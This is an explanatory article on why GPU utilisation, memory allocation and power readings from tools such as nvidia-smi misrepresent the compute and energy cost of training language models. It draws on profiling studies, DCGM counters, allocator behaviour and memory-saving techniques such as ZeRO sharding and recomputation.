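# Why GPU utilisation, memory allocation and power draw are weak proxies for the energy and compute cost of training language models

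## What does training a language model consume, and what do GPU monitors show?

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. Large models have billions of parameters and learn from trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all of the arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first designed to draw images but also suit the matrix multiplications of neural networks. A training run uses both computation and electricity, and people who pay for, study or regulate such runs often want to know how much of each it used.

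The monitoring tools that GPU makers ship with their drivers show each GPU's utilisation as a percentage, the amount of memory in use and the power draw in watts. Many people use these easily obtained readings as proxies for the energy and compute a training run uses, which are harder to measure. How accurate these proxies are depends on what a GPU does during training.

### The training step

Training proceeds in steps, each of which processes one batch of text. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides a step on a single GPU into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes the text layer by layer and produces predictions. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. In the optimiser step, the optimiser, the rule for updating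 the model, uses the gradients to adjust each parameter slightly.

Recent models typically use batches of 4 million to 60 million tokens, according to Hugging Face. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which works out to about 350,000 steps.

Training on a single GPU would take far too long, so many GPUs share the work. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and handles its own slice of the batch. Different slices give different gradients, so the GPUs have to average them before the update to keep the copies identical. A crude program finishes the backward pass before starting this exchange, which leaves the processors idle while the data moves. Better programs send the last layer's gradients while the backward pass is still working on the earlier layers. This overlap still takes capacity from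 the arithmetic, because the programs that move data between GPUs usually occupy the same processing blocks. Beyond roughly 512 GPUs, network delays can also grow too long for the overlap to hide. A training step therefore combines calculating, moving data and waiting, in proportions that depend on the model, the batch size and the cluster.

### Inside the GPU

A GPU consists of many identical processing blocks that share one large memory. NVIDIA calls these blocks streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The H100 SXM, the server version of its H100 chip, has 132 SMs (NVIDIA, 2022). The newer B200 has 148, according to Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*, which compares SMs to the cores of an ordinary processor.

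Each SM on an H100 contains four Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices and add up the results. They do nearly all the arithmetic of training. Other operations, such as adding two lists of numbers item by item, run on the SM's general-purpose cores. NVIDIA estimated at launch that the H100 could perform at most about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers with its Tensor Cores, and 120 trillion with its general-purpose cores. The main memory holds 80 GB and can deliver about 3 terabytes per second. Smaller, faster caches sit between it and the SMs.

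A kernel is a program that the GPU runs as one unit, such as a matrix multiplication. A training step is a long sequence of kernels.

The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A multiply-add, the most common operation in a neural network, counts as two FLOPs. Speed is measured in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* calculates a chip's peak speed by multiplying the number of operations one SM can perform per clock cycle, the number of SMs and the clock rate. For the older A100, which has 108 SMs at 1.41 GHz, the result is 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

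Kernels often fall well short of the peak because numbers have to arrive from memory before an SM can multiply them. NVIDIA's guide models a kernel as two overlapping activities, moving data and doing arithmetic, and the slower one sets the running time. A kernel is compute-bound if the arithmetic is slower and memory-bound if moving the data is slower.

The guide's example is a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, running on a V100, an older GPU with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and memory bandwidth of about 900 GB/s. If the layer processes 512 items at once and uses two bytes for each number, it performs 4.3 billion FLOPs and moves about 13.6 million bytes. At full speed, the arithmetic takes 34 microseconds and the data movement takes 15, so the kernel is compute-bound.

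When the same layer processes a single item, the arithmetic shrinks 512-fold and needs less than a tenth of a microsecond. But the GPU must still read all 8.4 million bytes of the layer's parameters, which takes about 9 microseconds. This kernel is therefore memory-bound, and the Tensor Cores are in use for less than 1 per cent of its running time. The larger job does 512 times as much arithmetic but takes less than four times as long.

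A quick test is to compare a kernel's FLOPs per byte moved with the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. If the kernel's ratio is higher, arithmetic limits its speed; if it is lower, memory bandwidth does. The layer performs 315 FLOPs per byte with 512 items and 1 with a single item, while the V100's threshold is 139. NVIDIA's launch figures for the H100 give a threshold of about 330, close to the 512-item layer's ratio. A kernel limited by arithmetic on one chip can therefore be limited by memory bandwidth on a newer one.

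Training with large batches consists mostly of big matrix multiplications, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) describes it as predominantly compute-bound. But every step also includes memory-bound work, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers and performs fewer than 10 FLOPs per byte in NVIDIA's table.

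### Operations, GPU-hours, electricity and emissions

When people ask what a training run cost, they may have any of four quantities in mind.

The number of operations depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of text. It is roughly the same on old and new chips, although some programs discard intermediate results to save memory and then recalculate them, which adds operations.

A GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, whether it is multiplying matrices or waiting for the network. Cloud companies commonly bill in this unit.

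Electricity is a matter of energy, and energy is easy to confuse with power. Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment, in watts. Energy is that rate added up over time:

E = ∫ P dt

If the power is steady, the energy used is power multiplied by time. An H100 SXM draws at most 700 watts, according to the specifications Lockwood lists. A ten-hour job at that power uses 7,000 watt-hours, or 7 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Suppose a change of settings lowers the draw to 500 watts but stretches the same job to 15 hours. The monitor now shows lower power, but the job uses more energy, 7.5 kWh.

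Emissions depend on how much electricity training uses and how the grid generated it, since a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant releases far more carbon dioxide than one from a hydroelectric dam. Manufacturing the hardware also causes emissions.

These quantities can move in different directions. Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, trained the image classifier ResNet50 on between 1 and 256 A100 GPUs. ResNet50 is far smaller than a modern language model, but they split the work using the data parallelism described above. In one series of runs, each GPU processed 256 images per update and every run went through the full dataset 100 times, so the total arithmetic barely changed with the number of GPUs. Training time fell steeply as they added GPUs, but the energy the GPUs used rose by about 15 per cent, from 17.6 kWh on one GPU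 to 20.3 kWh on 256, because the larger groups worked less efficiently and used more GPU-hours.

### What the screen displays

The usual monitor on NVIDIA hardware is nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on NVIDIA's monitoring library, NVML. It prints a table with the driver version at the top, a block of readings for each GPU, and a list of the processes using the GPUs. Modal's *GPU Glossary* reproduces a recent screen with the column headings below. The values are typical of an idle H100 NVL, a version of the chip with more memory and a lower power limit than the SXM.

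| Heading on the screen | Value when idle | What the reading is |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-Util | 0% | The share of a short, recent sampling period in which at least one kernel was running |
| Memory-Usage | 1294MiB / 95830MiB | The GPU memory in use at that moment, and the total |
| Pwr:Usage/Cap | 86W / 400W | The power draw of the whole board, and its current limit |

According to NVIDIA's manual, the power figure in nvidia-smi is an average over the last second on some GPU models and the latest single measurement on others. With no kernel running, the card still draws more than a fifth of its power limit. AMD supplies a similar tool, rocm-smi, for its GPUs.

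The appeal of these readings is mostly convenience. They cost nothing, they are available on almost any machine with a suitable GPU, and nobody has to change a line of the training code to get them. The Kempner Institute's *Performance Monitoring*, a handbook page for users of a Harvard computing cluster, gives a one-line command that prints all three, in essence:

`nvidia-smi --query-gpu=utilization.gpu,memory.used,power.draw --format=csv`

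Often even that is unnecessary. Many researchers record their experiments with Weights & Biases, a service whose *System Metrics* lists GPU utilisation and allocated memory among the things it logs automatically. For AMD GPUs, the service also logs power in watts. The charts appear beside the model's accuracy by default.

In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) describe nvidia-smi as easy to use but limited in the data it provides. They say NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) provides more and better data but requires additional software.

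Some user guidance also encourages readers to overestimate what these numbers show. *Basic commands for GPU-usage*, from Norway's national computing service, Sigma2, presents memory use and GPU utilisation as signs that a job is using a GPU well. The cluster documentation at HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, describes the GPU-Util field as "GPU compute utilization percentage", which a newcomer will probably take to mean the share of the chip's computing capacity in use. The Kempner Institute warns its users against that interpretation, but it calls the power reading "a rough proxy for how hard the GPU is working".

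### What a good proxy must do

A useful proxy rises and falls with the quantity it stands for. It must also keep doing so when the model, hardware or settings change, which is much harder.

Huber and colleagues also trained FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model, and ran experiments on both A100 and H100 machines. Energy rose roughly linearly with GPU-hours, but the slope differed substantially between the trainings and between the types of hardware. It also changed with the number of samples and updates the GPUs processed per hour. Someone who has measured the slope for one model on one machine can estimate the energy of the next similar run fairly well from its GPU-hours alone, but using that slope for a different model or a newer chip could give a badly wrong answer.

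The three monitor readings also describe only an instant or about a second, whereas the energy and compute used in training are totals over the whole run. Of the three, only power gives one of these totals when added up over time, and that total covers only the electricity used by the GPU board. Adding up utilisation gives the hours in which some kernel was running, and adding up memory gives gigabyte-hours, neither of which measures operations or energy.

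The usual measure for the arithmetic is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the FLOP/s that a model's training needs in theory at its observed speed, divided by the hardware's peak FLOP/s. Enskat and Wiesner contrast MFU with GPU utilisation, which can be the same on GPUs of different makes or generations even when their speeds and power draws are quite different. They note that when a job becomes memory-bound, MFU drops while GPU utilisation may stay high.

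## What does 100 per cent GPU utilisation mean?

NVIDIA defines GPU utilisation as the share of the last sampling period in which at least one kernel was running. The period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. GPU utilisation doesn't depend on how many SMs are in use or how much arithmetic they do. If a kernel runs throughout the period on one of an H100's 132 SMs, GPU utilisation is 100 per cent, although less than 1 per cent of the SMs have any work. A kernel that fills all 132 SMs for half the period uses 66 times as much SM time, but GPU utilisation is only 50 per cent if nothing else runs.

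Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, tested this on an A100 by running an endless loop for 20 seconds and varying the number of SMs it occupied. The loop calculated nothing useful, however many SMs it used. A job on a single SM can show 100 per cent in nvidia-smi, whereas a finer counter from DCGM followed the share of SMs in use. On a research cluster at Princeton, they found that nvidia-smi also overstated SM use for real jobs, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

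### How a busy GPU can do little arithmetic

The share of its peak speed that a GPU reaches is roughly a product of three factors:

share of peak ≈ share of time with a kernel running × share of SMs busy in that time × share of those SMs' cycles in which the Tensor Cores work

If a kernel is always running, but only 80 per cent of the SMs have work and their Tensor Cores are active in 40 per cent of cycles, the GPU reaches at most 32 per cent of its peak throughput. GPU utilisation is still 100 per cent, because it measures only whether a kernel is running.

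Baviskar (2025) points out in *GPU Utilization is a Misleading Metric* that a GPU can show 100 per cent utilisation while only reading and writing memory, without doing any arithmetic. Sheinberg and colleagues say that activity in the copy engine, a separate unit for transferring data, also counts towards utilisation, although NVIDIA's definition mentions only kernels.

Small matrices can also leave SMs idle. A GPU cuts a matrix multiplication into blocks and assigns them to SMs, and a small multiplication may not produce enough blocks for every SM. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) profiled several models generating text on an H100. In Llama 3 8B, one multiplication in each layer produced only 96 blocks, which left 36 of the 132 SMs idle. This problem is less common in training than in text generation because training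 usually involves much larger matrices.

GPUs can also show 100 per cent utilisation while they wait for each other. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at Samsung SDS during the fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs. Seven steps before the end, one GPU ran out of text slightly before the others and moved on to the exchange that precedes saving the model, while the other 15 were still combining their gradients. Neither exchange could finish. A communication kernel keeps running while it waits, so those 15 GPUs showed 100 per cent utilisation for three hours while training made no progress.

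The hang cost 48 GPU-hours, and the loss of about five hours of unsaved training brought the total to roughly 130. The electricity use was quite different from that of normal training. At about 190 watts each, the 16 GPUs used about 9 kWh during the hang, whereas three hours of normal training at about 1,000 watts would have used 48 kWh. Kim and colleagues recorded these typical values:

| State of the run | GPU utilisation | Power per GPU |
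|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% on all GPUs | 940–1,040 W |
| Communication | 100% on all GPUs | about 640 W |
| Waiting for training data | 55–100%, uneven across GPUs | about 575 W |
| Deadlock | 0% on one GPU, 100% on the rest | about 190 W |
| Idle | 0% on all GPUs | about 135 W |

The wattages apply only to this hardware and firmware, but GPU utilisation read 100 per cent at power draws that differed by a factor of five.

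In *Multi-level Analysis of GPU Utilization in ML Training Workloads*, Delestrac, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) profiled single training steps of ResNet-50, the language model BERT and the recommendation model DLRM. Kernels were running for close to 100 per cent of the time in most set-ups. On the A100, however, the Tensor Cores were active for less than 35 per cent of the time. Kernels that never used them took up between 30 and 95 per cent of the training time, depending on the workload. All three models are small by current standards, and the larger matrix multiplications of a modern language model probably keep the Tensor Cores busier.

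### The Trainy case

Baviskar's article describes a language model training run at a customer of Trainy, a company that sells software for managing GPU clusters. The team had already followed the standard advice to load data faster, use 16-bit arithmetic, choose a more efficient optimiser and rent suitable hardware. GPU utilisation reached 100 per cent and power draw was high, but MFU was only about 20 per cent. Baviskar puts the usual MFU for language model training at 35 to 45 per cent.

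A profiler showed that the softmax kernel had high GPU utilisation but kept few SMs busy. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and a simple implementation reads the scores from memory and writes results back several times, with little arithmetic in between. A fused kernel combines these operations with adjacent ones, so intermediate results stay inside the SM. Trainy replaced several parts of the model with existing fused kernels and changed how the GPUs divided the work. MFU rose to 38 per cent, and Baviskar says training became four times faster.

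These two figures do not match. For the same model on the same number of GPUs, a rise in MFU from 20 to 38 per cent makes training 1.9 times faster, and the article does not explain the rest of the reported speedup. It is also a single case, from a vendor with a service to sell. Whatever the exact speedup, GPU utilisation was already at its maximum before the improvements, so it could not have risen to reflect them.

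GPU utilisation is also close to its maximum in other large runs. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for developing language models, reports a median of 98.4 per cent for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes. Most of these jobs were continued pretraining. With so little variation, the metric is hardly useful for telling an efficient large run from an inefficient one. AMD's rocm-smi has the same weakness because its GPU utilisation also measures active time, according to Enskat and Wiesner.

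### Why a lower reading can mean faster training

Speeding up the kernels can make GPU utilisation fall. Suppose the GPU spends 90 milliseconds of a training step running kernels and 10 milliseconds idle while the CPU prepares the next ones, so GPU utilisation is 90 per cent. If better kernels run in half the time and the gaps stay the same, the step takes 55 milliseconds. GPU utilisation drops to 82 per cent, but training is 1.8 times as fast.

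Delestrac and colleagues found that switching ResNet-50 from 32-bit arithmetic to a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit lowered GPU utilisation but raised the number of images processed per second at the fastest batch sizes. When they trained DLRM in two software frameworks, PyTorch kept the GPU busy 99.3 per cent of the time and TensorFlow 87.4 per cent, yet TensorFlow processed 4.4 times as many examples per second. They suggest that TensorFlow made better use of the Tensor Cores.

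A low average can also hide short bursts of efficient work. A GPU that runs at full speed for 0.3 seconds and waits for 0.7 has the same GPU utilisation as one that spends 30 per cent of its time on tiny kernels. Sheinberg and colleagues compared readings taken every 10 seconds, every second and every 100 milliseconds, and found that the slower rates missed many of the peaks and troughs. In one job, probably AI training, 16 GPUs sat idle for one second in every seven while they waited for the network. Even 100 milliseconds is a long interval for a GPU, since many kernels finish in microseconds.

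Monitoring systems often leave more time between readings than the sampling period. If the period is one second and a system queries nvidia-smi once a minute, the readings cover at most a sixtieth of the run.

### Finer counters

NVIDIA GPUs have hardware counters that record activity inside the SMs. *Profiling*, part of NVIDIA's DCGM documentation, defines several measures based on these counters. Two of these measures, SM activity and SM occupancy, are defined in terms of warps, which are groups of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together.

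**SM activity** is the share of time in which an SM has at least one active warp, averaged over all SMs. A kernel that runs continuously on a fifth of the SMs gives 20 per cent, and so does a kernel that fills every SM for a fifth of the time. In the example of one busy SM out of 132, SM activity is below 1 per cent, rather than 100 per cent. NVIDIA regards 80 per cent or more as necessary for effective use, but not sufficient, because a warp counts as active even while it waits for data from memory.

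**SM occupancy** is the number of warps present on an SM as a share of the maximum it can hold, which is 64 on an H100. With more warps, the SM is more likely to have another to run when one has to wait, which helps most when memory limits the speed. For compute-bound work, higher occupancy doesn't necessarily mean better use. Siavashi and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention-3, a highly optimised attention kernel that keeps 7.6 warps on each SM, or 12 per cent of the hardware maximum. But each warp needs so many registers and so much fast memory that only eight can fit, so the kernel is at 95 per cent of its own limit.

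Rules of thumb for occupancy can therefore mislead. *Could my job run faster?*, a guide from the Canadian AI institute Mila, rates an occupancy of about 10 per cent as poor and 50 per cent or more as great. FlashAttention-3 would score badly on that scale. The guide also describes occupancy as the fraction of computing units that are working, which is closer to the definition of SM activity.

**Tensor Core activity** is the share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active. Of the DCGM measures, it comes closest to measuring the arithmetic of training, but it does not count operations. In an example in NVIDIA's documentation, a test program on an A100 reaches about 93 per cent Tensor Core activity and 253 trillion FLOP/s, which is 81 per cent of the chip's peak of 312 trillion. Some of the difference could come from a clock running below its nominal speed, which lowers FLOP/s but not the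 share of cycles that are active.

Tensor Cores can also use cycles to process padding. Siavashi and colleagues studied an H100 instruction that always processes 64 rows of a matrix. If a model generates text for eight users at once, only eight rows contain real data and the other 56 are padding. The researchers calculate that compute throughput readings then overstate the useful multiplication by a factor of 8, rising to 64 with a single user. Training uses large batches, which fill most of these rows.

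**Memory-bandwidth activity** is the share of cycles in which data moves to or from the GPU's main memory. In practice it peaks at about 80 per cent, so a reading of 75 per cent is close to the limit. It helps distinguish memory-bound work from compute-bound work. In NVIDIA's test program, for example, it stays at zero while the Tensor Cores are almost fully active. But it doesn't separate necessary traffic from unnecessary traffic, such as an unfused softmax moving the same numbers back and forth.

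DCGM updates these measures once a second by default, and can do so as often as every 100 milliseconds. Some GPUs cannot record all the measures at once, so DCGM alternates between groups of counters and estimates each measure from a sample of the time. DCGM needs administrator rights, and users have to pause it before running NVIDIA's more detailed profilers.

GPM, a newer interface inside NVML, avoids the extra installation. A program takes a sample at the start and end of an interval, and NVML calculates the averages between them. According to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*, GPM works on Hopper GPUs, the generation of the H100, and newer ones. Its counters run continuously, so they include short bursts that periodic readings miss. Wassermann and colleagues noted in January 2026 that users could not retrieve the raw counts, but NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* now lists running totals since the last reboot,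 including the number of cycles in which Tensor Cores were active. Subtracting the total at the start of a run from the total at the end gives a figure for the whole run, which the percentages from nvidia-smi cannot provide.

Two reports of 70 per cent "SM utilisation" may describe quite different things, because sources define the term differently. In GPM, it means the percentage of SMs that were busy. Siavashi and colleagues use it to mean throughput relative to the hardware's peak. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) uses it to mean the number of SMs a kernel needs.

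### How well the counters track power

Wassermann and colleagues tested how closely several of these measures follow power draw. They recorded data once a minute for four weeks from 52 nodes with four H100s each at RWTH Aachen University, while users ran their normal jobs. They calculated power from the GPUs' cumulative energy counters. The table gives the correlation between each measure and power, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

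| Measure | Source | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | nvidia-smi, sampled | 0.79 |
| GPU utilisation | GPM, continuous counters | 0.86 |
| SM occupancy | GPM | 0.84 |
| SM utilisation | GPM | 0.95 |

GPU utilisation predicted power better when it came from continuous counters than from nvidia-smi, which also rounds its reading to a whole percentage, although both nominally measure the same quantity. Counting busy streaming multiprocessors (SMs) improved the prediction more. Based on the squared correlations, a straight-line fit to the nvidia-smi reading accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation in power, and a fit to SM utilisation for about 90 per cent.

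The correlation of 0.79 comes from a mixture of jobs on a university cluster, where GPU utilisation varies widely. It would probably be much weaker among large training runs that all sit near 100 per cent. Even where utilisation tracks power well, it may not track how much arithmetic the GPU does.

SM utilisation is also flawed. In the Aachen data it sometimes exceeded GPU utilisation, which should be impossible because an SM can only be busy while a kernel is running. Wassermann and colleagues traced this to GPM measuring SM utilisation in clock cycles. An idle GPU slows its clock, so idle time counts for less than busy time. If a GPU keeps every SM busy at 2,000 MHz for half of an interval and idles at 345 MHz for the other half, the busy half contains 2,000 of every 2,345 cycles, so GPM reports SM utilisation of 85 per cent instead of 50.

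They developed a correction that uses clock readings from nvidia-smi and checked it against a detailed profiler on a chemistry program and several standard scientific computing benchmarks. The average error in SM utilisation fell from 28 percentage points to 2.3, and the error in occupancy fell from 8.7 points to about 1. Tensor Core utilisation seems to depend on the clock in the same way.

### Finding idle and stalled GPUs

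GPU utilisation is much more informative when it is low. A reading that stays at zero means that no kernel is running, which usually deserves attention if the GPU is reserved for training. Sheinberg and colleagues found that jobs that never used their GPUs took up 2.8 per cent of all reserved GPU time at Princeton, mostly in reservations of more than eight hours.

NVIDIA warns that the utilisation reading can be high while the driver starts up, because the GPU is checking its memory. nvidia-smi doesn't support the reading on GPUs that an administrator has split into separate instances.

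Idle GPUs also use more electricity than a reading near zero suggests. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) monitored 756 GPUs at an academic cluster for 31 days. They looked for periods of at least five seconds in which a program was loaded but computation, memory traffic and communication were all close to zero. They needed DCGM's finer counters as well as NVML to identify these periods. One L40S GPU drew about 110 watts in this state, compared with 35 watts after the program ended.

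Such periods made up 19.7 per cent of the time that programs were loaded and 10.7 per cent of the energy. For training jobs, the figures were 13 and 6 per cent. Nearly half of the periods followed a data transfer between the GPU and the rest of the server, and another 17 per cent followed network traffic. Many of these GPUs were therefore probably waiting for data.

Comparing GPUs within a job can help find the cause. Kim and colleagues suspect a deadlock if one GPU stays at zero while the rest stay at 100 per cent. If only the GPU responsible for saving the model drops to zero, the run is probably writing a checkpoint and should resume within about two minutes. Uneven readings across the GPUs suggest that some are short of data. The Kempner Institute treats dips between training steps as a sign of slow data loading, and recommends testing for it by replacing the dataset with random numbers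 of the same shape. If training becomes noticeably faster, the input pipeline is slowing it down.

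## What does the amount of GPU memory in use say about cost?

The memory figure in nvidia-smi counts the bytes that programs have reserved at that moment, whether or not anything is reading or writing them. It is easy to confuse with two measures of memory activity.

nvidia-smi can also report a percentage called memory utilisation, which sounds like the share of memory in use. NVIDIA defines it as the share of the last sampling period in which the GPU was reading or writing its main memory. It has the same weakness as GPU utilisation, because a kernel that reads a trickle of data throughout the period can score 100 per cent. Achieved bandwidth is the amount of data that actually moves per second. DCGM's memory-bandwidth activity, multiplied by the chip's peak bandwidth, gives an estimate of it. An H100 SXM's memory peaks at 3.35 terabytes per second, so a reading of 50 per cent means about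 1.7.

A GPU with nearly full memory may be idle. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, collected 18 days of readings from 14 H100s on a production cluster. Some held as much as 77 of their 80 GB while utilisation was zero.

### Why the reading overstates what a job needs

Requesting memory from the driver is slow, so training frameworks limit how often they do it. PyTorch's caching allocator keeps blocks of memory for reuse after the program has finished with them, instead of returning them to the driver. According to PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017), nvidia-smi still counts this unused memory as used. If a job's data peaks at 60 GB during the backward pass and then shrinks to 30 GB, nvidia-smi will normally still show 60 GB or more.

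In PyTorch, `memory_allocated()` returns the number of bytes occupied by tensors, the arrays of numbers in a model, while `memory_reserved()` returns the total number of bytes the allocator holds.

Some of the reserved memory may also be unusable. If the batch size grows slightly between steps, some of the new tensors no longer fit in the old blocks, and others fit but leave a small part of the block unused. These unused parts add up in a model with 50 or more layers, and the allocator may then fail to find room for a tensor even though the total free space is large enough. PyTorch's *When does fragmentation occur in the CUDA caching allocator?* (2026) says that users often find the extra reserved memory very surprising.

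JAX, a framework that Google developed, reserves 75 per cent of the GPU's memory when a program runs its first operation, according to JAX's *GPU memory allocation*. On an 80 GB H100, that is about 60 GB, even if the program only adds two numbers. Users can lower the share or turn the behaviour off, but only one setting makes JAX release memory it is no longer using, and the documentation describes it as very slow.

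The driver may reserve a small amount of GPU memory even when the GPU has no work. Each process also needs a CUDA context, the state that NVIDIA's driver maintains for a program using the GPU. This context typically takes 100 to 600 MiB, according to Lyceum's *memory profiling pytorch*, a vendor's guide. NVIDIA warns that on servers where the operating system manages GPU memory, pages may stay occupied after a process ends.

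PyTorch's counters, by contrast, understate memory use because they leave out the CUDA context and any memory that other libraries allocate directly. PyTorch's *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) gives the example of NCCL, the library that NVIDIA GPUs use to exchange data. The memory a job needs therefore usually lies between PyTorch's peak allocated figure and the nvidia-smi reading.

### What fills the memory

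*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, divides the contents of GPU memory into model states and residual states. Model states are the weights, the gradients and the data the optimiser keeps. Residual states are activations, temporary buffers and memory fragments too small to use. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses to calculate the gradients.

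The paper's standard case is mixed-precision training with Adam, a common optimiser. Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, but Adam updates a 32-bit master copy of the weights. It also stores running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square. The table applies this budget to a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Content | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion parameters |
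|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total before activations | 16 | 112 GB |

The weights alone would fit easily on an 80 GB H100, but the full set would not. Activations need additional memory, which grows with the batch size and the length of the text.

Some developers use fewer than 16 bytes per parameter. The developers of the language model A.X K1 kept the main weights and gradients in 32 bits but stored Adam's averages in 16, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). That comes to 12 bytes per parameter, plus any lower-precision working copy of the weights.

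Memory use doesn't depend on how long training lasts. Adam's averages are allocated at the first optimiser step, and after that the model states stay the same size. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token, so one step of a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 million tokens needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A million steps need a million times as many FLOPs, but memory use stays at 112 GB plus activations.

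Memory use can also be a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic in a training step. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token through only a few. If a layer has 128 experts and uses four per token, it stores 32 times as many expert parameters as each token uses. *OOM* (2026), a paper on fitting such models into limited memory, notes that full training keeps Adam's averages and master weights for every expert. In a model that consists mostly of experts, doubling their number therefore nearly doubles the size of the model states but barely changes the arithmetic per token.

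Those extra parameters can still slow training. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that adding experts lowered throughput in their early tests, even though the useful work per token was nearly constant. The GPUs have to exchange gradients and run optimiser updates for all the parameters.

### When less memory means more work

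Activation recomputation saves memory by doing some of the arithmetic twice. The program discards most activations during the forward pass and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them. Toktassyn and Park (2026), in *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs*, set out the cost. If a forward pass takes F operations, the backward pass takes about 2F, because it calculates gradients for both the inputs and the weights of each layer. Recomputing everything adds one more forward pass:

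F + 2F = 3F becomes F + F + 2F = 4F

Total compute rises by a third while the memory reading falls. For a model with N parameters, compute goes from about 6N to 8N FLOPs per token, or from 42 billion to 56 billion in the 7-billion-parameter example.

Tao and colleagues found that recomputing every block of the model removed nearly two thirds of the activation memory and lowered peak memory by about a quarter, but reduced throughput by about a fifth. Training on the same text would then take about 25 per cent more GPU-hours.

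Toktassyn and Park also measured energy, though on vision models with only 21 to 32 million parameters. Their method recomputes a layer only when memory use passes a threshold. It reduced peak memory by 43 to 79 per cent and raised energy use by 9 to 30 per cent. These models are hundreds of times smaller than a typical language model, so the percentages may not carry over, but the method should still reduce peak memory and raise energy use.

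Developers often limit the extra computation by recomputing only operations that take up a lot of memory but need little computation to repeat. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that this selective approach adds less than 5 per cent to computation, compared with about 33 per cent for recomputing whole layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, recomputing whole layers also repeats the communication that sends tokens to their experts. The A.X K1 developers chose selective recomputation after full recomputation slowed their preliminary runs by several tens of per cent.

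Sharding reduces the memory in use on each GPU without changing the arithmetic. In ordinary data parallelism, each GPU holds all the model states, so eight GPUs training the 7-billion-parameter model would need 112 GB each. ZeRO divides the states among the GPUs in stages. The first stage splits only the optimiser's data, including the master weights, and lowers the requirement to 38.5 GB per GPU. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) notes that this stage does not change the volume of communication. Splitting the gradients and weights as well lowers the requirement to 14 GB per GPU.

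With the weights split, however, each GPU has to collect every layer's weights from the others before using them, once in the forward pass and usually again in the backward pass. By the standard formulas in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each GPU sends about 24.5 GB per step to combine the gradients in ordinary data parallelism. Full sharding raises this traffic by about 50%, to about 37 GB. If the GPUs process the batch in several smaller portions, they may have to collect the weights again for each portion.

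Offloading moves some data to the server's ordinary memory, which the GPU reading doesn't include. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) does this with model states. The data then has to travel between the GPU and the rest of the server, usually over a PCIe link much slower than the GPU's own memory. Tao and colleagues tried offloading activations but decided against it because PCIe was the bottleneck.

Memory use and cost can also fall together. The A.X K1 developers raised throughput by about 10 per cent with 8-bit arithmetic, and Tao and colleagues found that an 8-bit format could speed up large matrix multiplications and shrink some stored activations. A lower memory reading could therefore come from extra arithmetic, extra communication or a more efficient number format, and the reading alone is not enough to tell which.

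### The energy of holding and moving data

GPU memory stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell, typically at least once every 32 milliseconds. It refreshes all the rows, whether or not they contain useful data. Refresh power therefore depends on how much memory the GPU has, not on how much a program has reserved.

Vadari tested this on four GPU models by opening a CUDA context, reserving more and more memory and leaving the GPU otherwise idle.

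| GPU | No program | CUDA context open | Largest amount reserved | Change in power as memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 71.8 W | 121.7 W | 64 GB | +0.34 W |
| A100 | 53.7 W | 80.0 W | 72 GB | −0.09 W |
| L40S | 35.6 W | 102.7 W | 40 GB | +0.08 W |
| B200 | 181.7 W | 233.6 W | 32 GB | +0.60 W |

Filling the memory changed power by less than 1 watt on every GPU tested. Vadari tested only one GPU of each model and increased the allocation in a fixed order, so slow temperature changes could account for differences this small. The H100 drew almost the same power with a 7-billion-parameter language model loaded as it did with a similar amount of empty memory reserved.

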